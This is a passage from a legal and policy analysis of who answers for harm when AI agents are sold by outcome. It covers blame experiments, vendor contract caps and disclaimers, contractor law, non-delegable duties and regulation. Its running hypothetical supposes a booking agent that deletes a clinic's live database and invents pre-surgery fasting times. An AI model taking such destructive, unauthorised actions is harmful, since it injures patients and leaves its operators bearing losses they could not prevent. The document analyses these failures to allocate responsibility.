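When people can see the chain of delegation, they shift blame depending on what the user ordered. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. If the user had told it only to make money, participants rated the user's blame at about 50 out of 100 and the AI's at 74. If the user had also ordered the hacking, they rated the user's at 87 and the AI's at 47. We can't attribute the whole difference to leaving the choice of method to the AI, because the user who ordered the hacking was also a criminal.

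The experiments that lengthened the chain are more useful here, because the user's conduct barely changes. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped its security tests, ratings for the goal-setting user fell, while those for the AI hardly moved. When they described the AI as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that acts, the user's blame dropped from 50 to 28. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so adding a party did not force another's rating down. Selling an outcome puts a seller and a model developer between the clinic group and the patient, and this evidence suggests that each addition would make the clinic group look less to blame.

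Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens to the blame that people put on the software. They asked 199 American volunteers to act as jurors and divide fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, its user and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault. In one scenario, resembling harm B, an AI deletes business data. One juror put 65% of the fault on the AI and declined to blame the company separately because "it wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

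The researchers then told the jurors that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. If the deploying company answers for its software, it should take on the AI's whole share. In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of that share went to the victim or the user instead. Many of these jurors had only raised everyone else's percentage in proportion, but in 27% of cases the victim or the user gained more than a proportional increase would explain.

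One juror first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI removed, the juror raised the victim's share to 25% and lowered the company's to 30%. Where the law deducts the victim's share of fault from the award, the same shift in harm A would cut the patient's award from $900,000 to $750,000. Some jurors also learned of rules with thresholds, where a small change in the percentages could wipe out the award or make one defendant pay everything. They rarely moved a percentage across a threshold, so jurors may not correct the result even when they can see what it costs the victim.

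Neither experiment includes a buyer, an outcome seller and a model developer as separate companies. Nguyen and colleagues treat the deployer and the developer as one, reasoning that two companies can divide responsibility by contract. How the AI is described may also affect the result. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* compares two accounts of a medical chatbot whose dangerous advice put patients in hospital, one presenting it as an agent and the other as an instrument. The description affected how much responsibility readers assigned to the chatbot and its maker, which gives sellers a reason to call their products agents.

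### From the laboratory to a contract

The stakes in these games were small, at most 60 cents for cheating in the die game and an extra 12 Swiss francs for the unfair split in Zurich. Larger sums could tempt people more or make them more careful. Participants also acted as individuals for themselves, while a clinic group has a compliance officer, a reputation and patients it wants to return. That difference could reverse the effect. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites bargaining games in which people acted more fairly through a programmed agent, and studies in which delegation made them more selfish. In the collective-risk game, where a group does well only if its members contribute enough to a shared target, delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative. A clinic group that loses patients after every bad booking has incentives closer to those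 in the collective-risk game than to those in the die game.

The experiments mostly support diluted care, one of the four ways accountability can fail. They show that people can shed blame by delegating, that many delegate for that reason, and that some then accept conduct they would not engage in themselves. The evidence that people check less is weaker. The closest is in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), which cites research in which people reduced their effort when an AI's predictions were confident. An experiment on the clinic's problem would give each of two companies the chance to check the fasting instructions and count how often neither did.

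Nguyen and colleagues' results give some support to misplaced liability, since a patient who takes on part of the software's blame is held responsible for an error that the patient probably could not have caught. The games cannot test for a liability gap or uncollectable liability, because they have no courts and a punished player's points vanish instead of going to the victim.

The experiments also leave out the contract, which could undo the effect or make it worse. In Zurich, the punishers chose to spare the delegators, and no rule required people who handed over a decision to pay for the result. A manager who knows that the clinic group will owe an injured patient $1,000,000 has a reason to have the instructions checked, whoever the public would blame. That reason is much weaker if the manager believes, rightly or wrongly, that the seller has agreed to cover the loss.

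## What the seller promises the buyer, and what it disclaims

The clinic group's manager can check the contract to see whether the seller will pay if a patient is injured. Under the standard terms that several AI sellers publish, the seller usually won't. Large customers can negotiate changes, but smaller ones mostly accept the published terms.

### Sierra's terms, clause by clause

Sierra runs a platform for customer-service agents that other businesses use to serve their own customers. Sierra's *Platform Services Agreement* (2026) sets the general rules, and a separate order form sets each business's price.

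Sierra's only promise about performance is that the platform will work "substantially as described" in its documentation, meaning its manuals and readme files. It also promises that it has the necessary rights, that using the platform won't infringe anyone's intellectual property, and that it will obey the laws that apply to its own side of the deal. It disclaims every other warranty, including fitness for a particular purpose, which normally protects a buyer who relied on the seller to supply something suitable. In harm A, where the agent gives a patient wrong instructions before an operation, the clinic group would therefore have to find a statement in the documentation that the agent failed to meet.

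The buyer also acknowledges that the agent's output may be "inaccurate, incomplete or otherwise inappropriate for a given use case", and accepts responsibility for evaluating its accuracy before relying or acting on it. That makes sense when an employee reads a draft before sending it, but when an agent talks directly to patients, nobody can read its messages first. If a receptionist spent two minutes checking each of the clinic group's 50,000 bookings, that would take about 1,670 hours a year, most of a full-time job and much of the work the group paid to hand over.

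Sierra calls the software a "Customer Agent", defined as a system "developed by or on behalf of Customer", and makes the buyer responsible for the agent's operation to the extent that it fits that definition. Read literally, the definition could include an agent that Sierra's own engineers built for the clinic group. The clinic group could reply that Sierra's definition of its platform also includes these agents, so the promise about documentation covers them. Patients who talk to the agent are "Authorized Users", and the buyer is responsible to Sierra for what its authorized users do.

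Stricter terms apply when the agent makes the first contact, as it would if the clinics had it phone patients who were due for a procedure. Sierra's *Horizon Service-Specific Terms* (2026) require the buyer to assess whether the agent is fit for purpose before using it. Anything the agent then does in line with the buyer's configuration is "deemed authorized by Customer", and any offer it makes counts as the buyer's own. The same clause states that the agent will act without human review of each action. The buyer therefore approves the agent once, in advance, and answers for what it does afterwards. But a test before launch is unlikely to catch rare errors. If the agent gives wrong instructions once in 10,000 bookings, a trial of 1,000 has only about a one-in-ten chance of catching the error.

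If the clinic group had configured the correct fasting time and the agent made up a different one, the clinic group could argue that it never authorized the message, because the agent did not follow the configuration. That argument does not release it from the indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. Under the Horizon terms, the buyer must defend Sierra against third parties' claims relating to any outbound communication and pay the damages, except to the extent that the claim arises from Sierra's own breach. Sierra promised little beyond conformity with its documentation, so an invented fasting time may not be a breach. If the patient sued Sierra and won, the clinic group could therefore have to pay the damages.

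Sierra's indemnity of the customer is much narrower. It covers claims that the platform infringes someone's intellectual property, but it excludes claims that arise from the agent's output and does not cover a patient's injury.

### Three other sellers

Cognition sells a coding agent, Serval sells agents that handle a company's internal IT requests, and OpenAI licenses models to companies like these. The table compares their standard terms with Sierra's.

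| | Promise about performance | Who checks the output | Cap on what the seller owes | Main exceptions to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra | Works substantially as documented | Buyer | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property claims; double for some data breaches |
| Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* (2026) | None | Buyer | 12 months' fees | Gross negligence; double for confidentiality breaches and indemnities |
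| Serval's *Master Services Agreement* | None about accuracy, though it promises to comply with the law | Buyer | 12 months' fees | Indemnities; some confidentiality breaches |
| OpenAI, May 2025 version | Works as documented in all material respects | Buyer | 12 months' payments | Gross negligence; indemnities |

Cognition promises the least. Its only warranties are that it is a properly formed company with the authority to sign. It disclaims liability for what happens when a buyer accepts its output or fails to review it, and it does not warrant that the service will "achieve any intended result". It also forbids customers from using the service where a failure could lead to death or injury, and from submitting protected health information. A clinic group that used an agent under these terms to prepare patients for surgery would be in breach of contract even if nothing went wrong.

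OpenAI's agreement requires a company that builds an application on its models to indemnify OpenAI against third parties' claims related to that application. If the patient sued OpenAI, the outcome seller would have to cover the claim. If the seller had terms like Horizon's, it could then pass the claim on to the clinic group, which is the buyer and the party that knows least about how the model works.

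The terms for OpenAI's own agents follow the same pattern. Its Dots are personal agents that can share content and make purchases for a user. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the user is responsible for the actions Dots take and for providing "oversight appropriate to the task".

### How typical these terms are

The four agreements are a small sample, but other studies found similar terms. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. The providers generally gave users the rights in the output and left them responsible for its correctness. Treude notes that the documents treat delegation as a kind of use, so the user is responsible for the result no matter how much the agent did alone. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, 2026) examined six generative AI services from the perspective of a European consumer and found that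 all six disclaimed any assurance of quality, even for paying customers.

Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* gives the best available count, using data from TermScout, which rates technology contracts.

| Term in the contract | AI vendors | Software-as-a-service vendors generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
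| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack does not give the number of AI contracts in the sample, which covers AI vendors in general, not outcome sellers. In the table, AI vendors cap their liability only slightly more often than other software companies do, but they leave out warranties much more often. TermScout's *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet). Here's Why* gives twelve months of fees as the usual cap in ordinary software contracts. Sierra and OpenAI both warrant conformity with documentation, so they are among the more generous AI vendors on warranties.

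The third premise of the thinning argument, that the seller's contract limits what the seller owes, is true, but this limit existed before anyone sold AI by the result. A clinic group whose receptionists used the software as a tool would probably have signed much the same cap. However, those terms depend on a person at the buyer reviewing the work, and an outcome sale removes that person without changing the terms.

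### Why a fee per result is not a warranty

A fee per result is only a condition on payment. If the result doesn't happen, the seller earns nothing, but it hasn't broken a promise. Under a warranty, the seller promises a certain quality, and the buyer can claim damages if the seller breaks that promise. Sellers and commentators often describe outcome pricing as if the seller stood behind the work in this way. Mondaq's *Path to Market*, for example, describes AI companies "charging only when customers realize tangible value", which covers only when the customer has to pay.

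| What the booking agent does | Fee | What covers the clinic group's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to complete a booking, and the patient goes elsewhere | None | Nothing, unless the seller promised a minimum number of bookings |
| Completes the booking but sends the wrong instructions | $2 | The warranties, indemnities and cap |
| Completes the booking, then deletes the database | $2 | The warranties, exclusions and cap |

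In the first row, the seller loses $2 whenever a booking fails, so the fee gives it a strong reason to get bookings finished. In the other two rows, the seller has earned its fee, and the harm falls under clauses like those in an ordinary software licence. Riskified's cover for fraudulent payments is different because it is both a way of charging and a promise about consequences.

The clinic group also cannot use the fees to recover its loss informally, because under Sierra's agreement payments are generally non-refundable and neither side may deduct what it thinks the other owes. The buyer also confirms that it has not relied on any assurance outside the agreement, which makes it hard to rely later on a sales presentation about accuracy. The clinic group could add a real warranty to the order form, but the agreement takes priority unless the form explicitly states that it modifies the agreement.

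### Harms A and B under the cap

The clinic group pays $100,000 a year, so a cap of twelve months' fees limits its recovery to $100,000.

| | Loss | Most the clinic group recovers | Least it bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A, if the clinic group pays the patient in full | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| Harm B, the deleted database | $400,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Both | $1,400,000 | $100,000 | $1,300,000 |

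The last row follows from a sentence in Sierra's agreement under which a second claim does not enlarge the limit.

These are best cases for the clinic group, and it could easily get less. The cap is based on fees paid in the twelve months before the first event that gives rise to liability. If that event came three months into the contract, the cap would be about $25,000, or less if an invoice was unpaid. The clinic group would also have to show that the seller breached the contract or was negligent, since the cap only limits what a successful claim can recover.

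In harm B the cap might not matter, because the contract may exclude liability for lost data altogether. Sierra excludes liability for any loss of data. Cognition accepts none for lost or destroyed data and makes the customer responsible for backups. Serval excludes lost data unless a security incident caused the loss. Sierra doubles its cap for some security incidents, to $200,000 here, but makes no matching exception to its data exclusion. The clinic group could argue that the $400,000 is the cost of rebuilding the database, and so a direct loss separate from the data itself. A court might accept that, but the seller would reply that a clause about lost data has little point if it doesn't cover a deleted database.

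A buyer may also be able to get around the limits by proving gross negligence, for which Cognition and OpenAI both leave liability uncapped. A clinic group with similar terms could try to show that the seller's conduct was far worse than ordinary carelessness, perhaps because the seller let the agent delete live records without confirmation and had seen such deletions before.

The cap also limits what the clinic group owes Sierra, which helps if the clinic group supplied the out-of-date insurance list that caused a harm. But the buyer's indemnities in the main agreement have no limit. The Horizon terms put the buyer's extra indemnity under the same heading, so it is probably unlimited too. A clinic group could be unable to recover more than $100,000 from Sierra and still have to pay an entire $1,000,000 judgment against Sierra.

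A cap tied to fees also rises and falls with the price of the work. If the clinics' receptionists had used the software themselves, on licences costing $20,000 a year, a twelve-month cap would have been $20,000, so the clinic group can recover up to five times as much under the outcome sale. If a human call centre had taken the bookings for $8 each, or $400,000 a year, the same clause would have covered all of harm B. Replacing people with software at a quarter of the price cuts the seller's maximum liability to a quarter without reducing the cost of the injury.

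### How outsourcing contracts differ

Companies bought finished work from outside firms long before AI agents existed. In StarTek's *Master Services Agreement* (2013), for example, the cable company Comcast appointed StarTek to provide call-centre services, which are close to what an AI customer-service agent provides now. Buyers of such services developed a set of contract terms for them.

The central term is the service level, a measurable target such as the share of calls answered within a minute. If the provider misses the target, the buyer gets a credit against its bill. The *Master Services Agreement* (2022) of Collin County, Texas, provides for service level credits and deliverable credits. LexisNexis' *Outsourcing Master Services Agreement Drafting*, a guide for lawyers, also covers benchmarking, inspections and audits, indemnities and insurance. Buyers negotiate the cap on the provider's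 liability deal by deal, and often get one higher than a year's charges.

Service credits and per-result fees both reduce the bill when the provider underperforms, but neither compensates anyone for an injury. Outsourcing contracts, however, also include warranties and indemnities. According to Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), outsourcing providers take responsibility for their staff's performance through service credits, warranties and indemnities, while the usual AI agent contract includes only a commitment that the software will be available. The law firm adds that software vendors typically keep the right to audit their customers but give them no right to audit the vendor's systems.

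Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that suppliers provide agents "as is", offer indemnities that rarely extend beyond intellectual property, and exclude the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause, such as lost profits, lost data and damage to reputation. They also make the customer responsible for legal compliance, even though the supplier largely controls how the agent behaves. The customer may then have to explain the agent's conduct to a regulator or a court without any contractual right to the logs. Clifford Chance calls this a "liability gap", but "misplaced liability" is more accurate, because in its examples the customer is usually liable and often pays for errors it could not have prevented. The article analyses no named contracts, and the firm advises clients on these deals, but Sierra's and Cognition's terms closely match its description.

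Faegre Drinker's main remedy is for the vendor to sell a service, which it performs with its AI agent, instead of licensing the agent to the customer. The vendor would then answer for the quality of the work, as any contractor does, and could pass on part of the savings in its price. The parties would agree on service levels for quality and timeliness, and the vendor would disclose where it uses AI and get the customer's approval. If a vendor refuses this arrangement, the firm suggests adding accuracy and error rates to the ordinary software contract, along with rights to audit and monitor the agent.

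On paper, this is very close to an outcome sale. The clinic group already pays for completed bookings and leaves the method to the seller, so in the commercial sense it buys a service, but it lacks the contract that normally comes with one. Mayer Brown (2026), in slides for clients, describes the mismatch as buying labor with software agreements.

Service levels would help less in harm A than in most disputes, because they measure average performance and the patient's injury is a single event. Suppose the clinic group negotiates a target of 99.9% accuracy for pre-operation instructions, and the agent errs once in 10,000 bookings. The target allows 50 wrong messages a year and the agent sends five, so the seller beats it in the same year that a patient is injured. To shift the $1,000,000 to the seller, the clinic group needs an indemnity for bodily injury, with a cap high enough to be useful.

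It is hard to tell how often buyers get such terms. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) reports a move towards outsourcing-style clauses, including warranties, outcome-based service levels, broader indemnities and audit rights. PYMNTS's *Contracting for Agentic AI Is Starting to Look Like Outsourcing* repeats the point for a business audience. But Sierra's standard terms from August 2026, six months after Mayer Brown's article, contain few of these clauses. The change could still be happening in negotiated deals, which the parties usually keep confidential.

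In April 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for the US federal government, approved a negotiated version of OpenAI's agreement, which is public. The customer no longer has to indemnify OpenAI, and the liability cap does not apply to personal injury or death resulting from OpenAI's negligence. If the clinic group's seller had agreed to the same exception to its cap, the group could have tried to recover the full $1,000,000 in harm A, if it could prove negligence. But OpenAI still warrants only that its services match their documentation, and the government remains solely responsible for evaluating the output.

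### What the terms cannot do to the patient

None of these limits binds the injured patient, who never signed the contract. Sierra's cap covers only what each party owes "to the other", and its agreement creates no rights or obligations for anyone else. If the patient proves that the seller was negligent, the seller owes the whole $1,000,000, regardless of its contract with the clinic group. This could change if the patient had to accept the seller's own terms before using the chat. A court would then have to decide whether that acceptance was binding.

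So the third premise does not stop the patient from suing the seller. The contract can still hurt the patient indirectly, because a clinic group that must cover $900,000 without the seller's help, and perhaps without insurance for it, may be unable to pay in full.

Some of these terms are also unenforceable between the companies themselves. Clifford Chance notes that certain jurisdictions do not let a supplier exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence, or for some obligations under data protection, employment and consumer law. California, whose law governs Sierra's agreement, does not enforce contracts that exempt a company from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. That rule would rarely help the clinic group, because testing an agent too little is careless, not malicious. The European Union bars manufacturers from excluding their liability to victims of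 defective products (see *Whether a finished outcome is a product or a service*), and a proposed US law, the AI LEAD Act, would limit such terms (see *Proposals to settle who answers*).

England's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from using a contract to limit its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and requires other limits on liability for negligence to be reasonable. The clinic group probably could not use the first rule to escape the cap in harm A, because the Court of Appeal held in 1987 that the rule protects the injured person and does not stop two businesses from agreeing which of them will bear the cost of compensation. The group would probably have to argue instead that the $100,000 limit was unreasonable, and a court would take into account that the group was a business, could have bought insurance, and had accepted the limit in return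 for bookings at $2 each.

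## When the buyer still answers for work it has handed over

The cap and the indemnities in the seller's contract affect harm A only if the clinic group owes the injured patient money. According to the second premise of the thinning argument, the group owes nothing because it no longer sees or directs the work. Negligence law in the United States and England starts from nearly the same position but makes exceptions, and in England one of them covers patients.

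### The rule for independent contractors

American courts usually apply the rule in section 409 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law, that someone who hires an independent contractor "is not liable for physical harm caused to another" by what the contractor or its staff do. In England, vicarious liability now covers some people whose work resembles employment, but it has never covered a truly independent contractor.

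The Ninth Circuit's *4.14 Independent Contractor*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, defines an independent contractor as someone who performs services for a party that has no right to control "the manner and means" of performing them.

The Iowa Supreme Court explained the reason for the rule in *Van Fossen v. MidAmerican Energy Company* (2009). Roger Van Fossen had worked for contractors at a power plant, and his wife died of a cancer associated with asbestos after years of washing his work clothes. He sued the plant's owners for failing to warn her. The court held that they had no duty to do so. It reasoned that companies usually hire contractors for work beyond their own expertise, so the contractor is best placed to understand the risks and take precautions. If hirers were responsible for those precautions, they would have to learn the contractor's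 trade.

An outcome sale fits the rule closely, because the clinic group pays for completed bookings and leaves the method to the seller. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares giving an AI agent a goal and letting it choose the steps to hiring a contractor. It concludes that liability for harmful steps should fall on the company that left the agent's powers unconstrained, not automatically on the person who set the goal. An outcome sale doesn't need this analogy, because the seller is a company that agreed to do the work.

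Under a California law called AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A clinic group in the state could still argue that an independent contractor did the work, because that defence does not depend on whether the contractor used people or machines.

So the general rule supports the second premise. The Iowa court's reasoning applies less well to harm A, though, because the clinics' nurses could check the instructions without learning a new trade.

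### Exceptions based on what the buyer did

The Massachusetts judge Wendlandt wrote that the exceptions to the rule "are so numerous" that it is hardly general any more. One exception depends on how the hirer chose the contractor, another on how much control the hirer kept, and a third on how dangerous the work was.

A hirer can be liable for choosing a contractor carelessly. In the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Alonzo v. Menholt*, a man injured in a crash and his wife sued a farm for choosing another farm as a contractor. The trial judge recognised this kind of claim, although the Supreme Court had not yet expressly adopted it. The clinic group's manager would be exposed to such a claim after comparing sellers on price alone. But the patient would also have to prove that a careful choice would have prevented the injury, which is hard if every reputable seller's agents make this mistake about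 once in 10,000 bookings.

The patient would also need the seller's test results and the clinic group's purchasing records. An i-law commentary on AI in Britain's National Health Service describes a similar claim, against a hospital trust for carelessly contracting with an AI provider, as "the claim of last resort".

The second exception covers a hirer that keeps control of the work. Esposito writes in *A Court's Silence Broken* that the general rule protects hirers because they don't control the details of how the work is done, so a hirer that keeps that control loses the protection. For the exception to apply, the Iowa court required the hirer to control the contractor's day-to-day operations. Under a comment in the Restatement, a general right to inspect the work or receive reports isn't enough. A clinic group that reads a sample of transcripts each week would therefore probably keep its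 protection, but one that writes the agent's script, including the fasting times, would probably lose it. If those times were wrong, the patient could sue the clinic group for its own mistake.

Many outcome buyers, including Fin's customers, fall between these two cases because they configure part of how the agent works. The more closely a buyer directs the agent to prevent harm, the weaker its claim to have hired an independent contractor. Reed and colleagues describe a similar problem in regulation, where a company that monitors carefully creates evidence that it knew of a risk, while one that monitors very little can plead ignorance. If buyers respond by supervising less, the contractor rule further dilutes care.

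The third exception covers work that is dangerous by nature, meaning that the danger remains even when the contractor does the work properly. Iowa's courts have applied it to roofing 80 feet above the ground, but not to paving near power lines, scaffolding on a house or, in the Van Fossen case, work around asbestos. Telling patients when to fast is safe when the instructions are right, so harm A probably falls outside the exception. A patient could reply that an AI agent makes some errors however carefully the seller runs it, so the danger does remain. Accepting that argument, though, would make a great deal of ordinary office work count as dangerous.

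### The swimming lesson

The remaining exception is the non-delegable duty. Despite its name, a party with this duty may hand over the work, but it still answers for any breach. An ordinary duty of care requires the clinic group to be careful in what it does itself, while a non-delegable duty requires it to make sure that whoever does the work is careful.

The leading English case is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). In 2000 a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. An independent contractor supplied the lessons to the council, including the teacher and the lifeguard. The girl alleged that they had been careless and that the council was legally responsible. Two lower courts rejected her claim that the council was responsible. The Supreme Court unanimously restored it and sent the case back for a trial of the facts,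 without deciding whether anyone had been careless.

Lord Sumption, who wrote the main judgment, worried about "the exception … eating up the rule". He listed five features that such cases share, leaving aside those about dangerous work and public roads. Harm A has most of them:

1. The injured person is a patient, a child, or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant for protection. The clinic's patient clearly qualifies.
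2. The two sides already had a relationship that put the injured person in the defendant's care, and from which a court can infer a duty to protect them. A patient whom the clinics have accepted for an operation has that relationship, but someone who messages the booking agent to ask about prices probably doesn't. Lord Sumption approved an earlier decision that a hospital did not answer for an outside laboratory's analysis of a tissue sample, because the hospital was not treating the patient.
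3. The injured person has no control over how the defendant performs the duty. The patient had no say in whether a nurse, a receptionist or the seller's software sent the instructions.
4. The defendant handed over a function that is an integral part of the duty, along with the care and control that go with it.
5. The contractor was negligent in that very function, and not in some side matter. A wrong fasting time meets the second half of this condition, because the instructions are the function that the clinic group handed over. The patient still has to prove negligence.

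The clinic group would probably dispute the fourth feature most strongly. It could argue that it handed over bookings, which are office work, and kept the medical care. Lord Sumption distinguished between performing a function and merely arranging it. He agreed that an education authority had not been liable for a careless taxi firm that drove children to school, because its duty was only to arrange and pay for the transport. A clinic group whose agent only offered appointment times could make a good argument on the same basis.

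But this agent also tells patients how to prepare for surgery, and that preparation is part of the treatment the clinics agreed to provide. A patient who stops eating at midnight does so because the clinic told them to, which is a mild form of the control Lord Sumption had in mind. The seller's contract may call the product a "completed booking", but that does not change what the clinic group undertook to do for its patients, so the patient has the better argument on these facts.

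Harm C, the wrong advice about insurance, fits this test much less well. The test concerns protection against injury, and the clinics took on these patients to treat them, not to look after their finances. The patients might do better to argue that the agent's statements were the clinic group's own, as a Canadian tribunal held when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger (see *Whether the seller or the software counts as the buyer's agent*).

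Lady Hale, who agreed with Lord Sumption, tested the result on three imaginary pupils, each injured in a careless swimming lesson. Amelia's parents pay for a private school, which promises them careful lessons by contract. Belinda's school employs its own swimming teachers and is vicariously liable for them. Clara's school hires a contractor. Without a non-delegable duty, Clara would be the only one unable to sue her school, which Lady Hale thought would baffle an ordinary person.

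The clinic example works the same way. If the clinic group's own receptionist carelessly typed the wrong fasting time, the patient could hold the group vicariously liable. If the seller's agent gave the wrong time, the contractor rule alone would leave the patient in Clara's position, merely because the group had changed how it buys office work. If the clinics charge their patients directly, the patients are closer to Amelia, because a private hospital is normally taken to promise that whoever does the work will do it carefully. They might then not need the five features.

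For English patients, then, the second premise fails in harm A if the seller was careless. The clinic group can try to recover from the seller what it pays the patient, up to the seller's cap, but the patient doesn't have to wait for that dispute to end. Lord Blackburn said in the 1880s that a party with such a duty may bargain for an indemnity from its contractor but remains liable to the people who are injured.

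In the United States, whether the buyer still answers for the work varies by state. According to a comment on the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction, which gives an example from Alaska, the contractor rule does not apply to non-delegable duties. A clinic group could still rely on section 409 in a state that does not recognise such a duty for its kind of care.

### When nobody was careless

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement does not bind courts, but lawyers expect judges to take it into account.

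In an example from the statement that is close to harm A, a National Health Service trust buys an AI diagnostic tool from another company and uses it on patients. According to *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), the trust cannot escape liability by blaming a defect on the tool's developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care it agreed to provide. That supports the patient in harm A. It also means the clinic group is not protected by the "dead end" Clifford Chance sees in vicarious liability for an AI agent, because a non-delegable duty is the clinic group's own.

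Lawyers describe the extent of this duty differently. According to Mishcon de Reya's summary of the statement in *AI and liability* (2026), the trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) discusses a clinician who reasonably relied on an AI's wrong output. The firm expects the defendant in that case to argue that the claim fails because nobody breached a duty.

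The two views are compatible if the seller or developer was careless, because then the clinic group pays for someone else's carelessness despite having been careful itself. The difficult case is when everyone was careful. Suppose the seller tested the agent thoroughly and monitored it, and it still invented a fasting time for one patient. The fifth *Woodland* feature requires the contractor to have been negligent. Lady Hale described the duty as seeing that whoever did the work did it "without fault", and Lord Blackburn denied that it was an absolute promise that no damage would occur. On that reasoning the patient recovers nothing from the clinic group in negligence, which leaves a liability gap.

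The patient could answer that a court should judge the message instead of the testing, and ask whether a careful nurse would have sent it. No English court has decided this. A nurse who told a patient the wrong time would usually be negligent, even on a busy day after years of good work. If courts hold the software's messages to that standard, selling the work as an outcome makes no difference to the patient. If they look only at the conduct of the people who built and tested the software, replacing the nurse with software takes away a claim the patient would otherwise have had.

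The buyer's duty may not cover a flaw in the underlying model. The duty can reach through more than one contractor, since Essex council delegated the lessons to Stopford and through her to the teacher. But the model developer supplies something the seller uses, rather than giving lessons or sending instructions, so it is more like the manufacturer of a tool. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), the House of Lords held that an employer with a non-delegable duty was not liable for a defect that a reputable manufacturer had carelessly left in a tool. Parliament later reversed that result, but only for employees. The clinic group could argue that a hidden flaw in the model is the same kind of defect. The Taskforce's example supports the opposite view, though the developer in that example made the diagnostic tool itself, not a general model underneath it.

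Clyde & Co identifies two ways the clinic group could recover money it has to pay: an indemnity in its contract, or a claim for contribution under a 1978 Act that lets one liable party recover a share from another. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* uses the phrase "squeezed middle" for companies that owe money to people below them in the supply chain and cannot pass the cost up. The firm's example is a company that builds an application on someone else's model, but a clinic group with a non-delegable duty to patients and a capped claim against its seller would be in the same position.

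### What regulators expect of firms that outsource

Financial regulators hold firms responsible for work they outsource, whether or not the contractor controlled how it was done. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 28, a firm that uses an outside supplier of digital services remains "fully responsible" for meeting its own legal obligations. In June 2023, the three main US banking regulators issued guidance under which a bank that uses third parties remains responsible for operating safely and obeying the law. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority also holds firms fully responsible for important functions that they outsource.

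These rules would apply to a bank that bought resolved complaints from an AI seller much as they apply to one that hired a call centre, regardless of how the seller charges. DORA also requires contracts for critical or important functions to give the firm rights to inspect and audit the supplier. AI sellers' standard terms often leave these rights out, so a bank would have to negotiate for them. A clinic group might never get such terms.

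Reed and colleagues found that some regulators have already rejected the argument that the software was to blame. The Dutch tax authority, whose scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected that defence because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for the result. British financial regulation goes further and makes named senior managers personally responsible, although a 2026 review for the Financial Conduct Authority left open how that should work when an AI agent has made the decision.

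In practice the responsibility is less strict than it sounds. Regulators publish guidance on how to comply, and a firm that followed it will often only have to fix the problem. An isolated failure is also hard to punish if the firm had sensible controls, because controls reduce risk but cannot remove it. For example, a bank whose agent misled five customers a year out of 50,000 might never face a penalty. Reed and colleagues call the resulting standard "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but less strict than a guarantee.

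A firm can be responsible to a regulator without owing money to a victim. A regulator can fine a bank or restrict its business, but the customer doesn't receive the fine. The Financial Conduct Authority can also require a firm to repay customers, and private customers can sue over breaches of many of its detailed rules. But they cannot sue over a breach of its Principles for Businesses, which set out the results that firms must achieve for their customers. So a customer who loses money because of an outsourced service may have no claim under the regulator's rules, even when those rules make the firm fully responsible for the service.

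Data protection law comes closer to compensating victims. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people harmed by a breach of the rules can claim compensation from the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. In harm B, where the agent deletes the booking database, the clinic group would normally be the controller of its patients' records, even though it bought the work as an outcome and the seller's software deleted the records. A patient harmed by the loss of their records could claim from the clinic group, unless it proved that it was not in any way responsible for the event.

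Regulators are also starting to oversee suppliers directly. In the UK, the government can designate companies the financial system depends on as "critical third parties", and Reed and colleagues expect it to designate major AI providers by the end of 2026. Designation would give the largest suppliers their own duties, mainly about managing risk. It would probably not affect most outcome sellers, which are too small for the financial system to depend on.

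### Who deploys the AI when the buyer receives only results

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system "under its authority" for more than personal purposes. These roles would be easy to assign if the AI were sold as a tool. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for companies, classifies a firm as a deployer if it licenses a chatbot for its website without modifying it or marketing it as its own. If the clinics' receptionists used the seller's software, the seller would be the provider and the clinic group would be the deployer.

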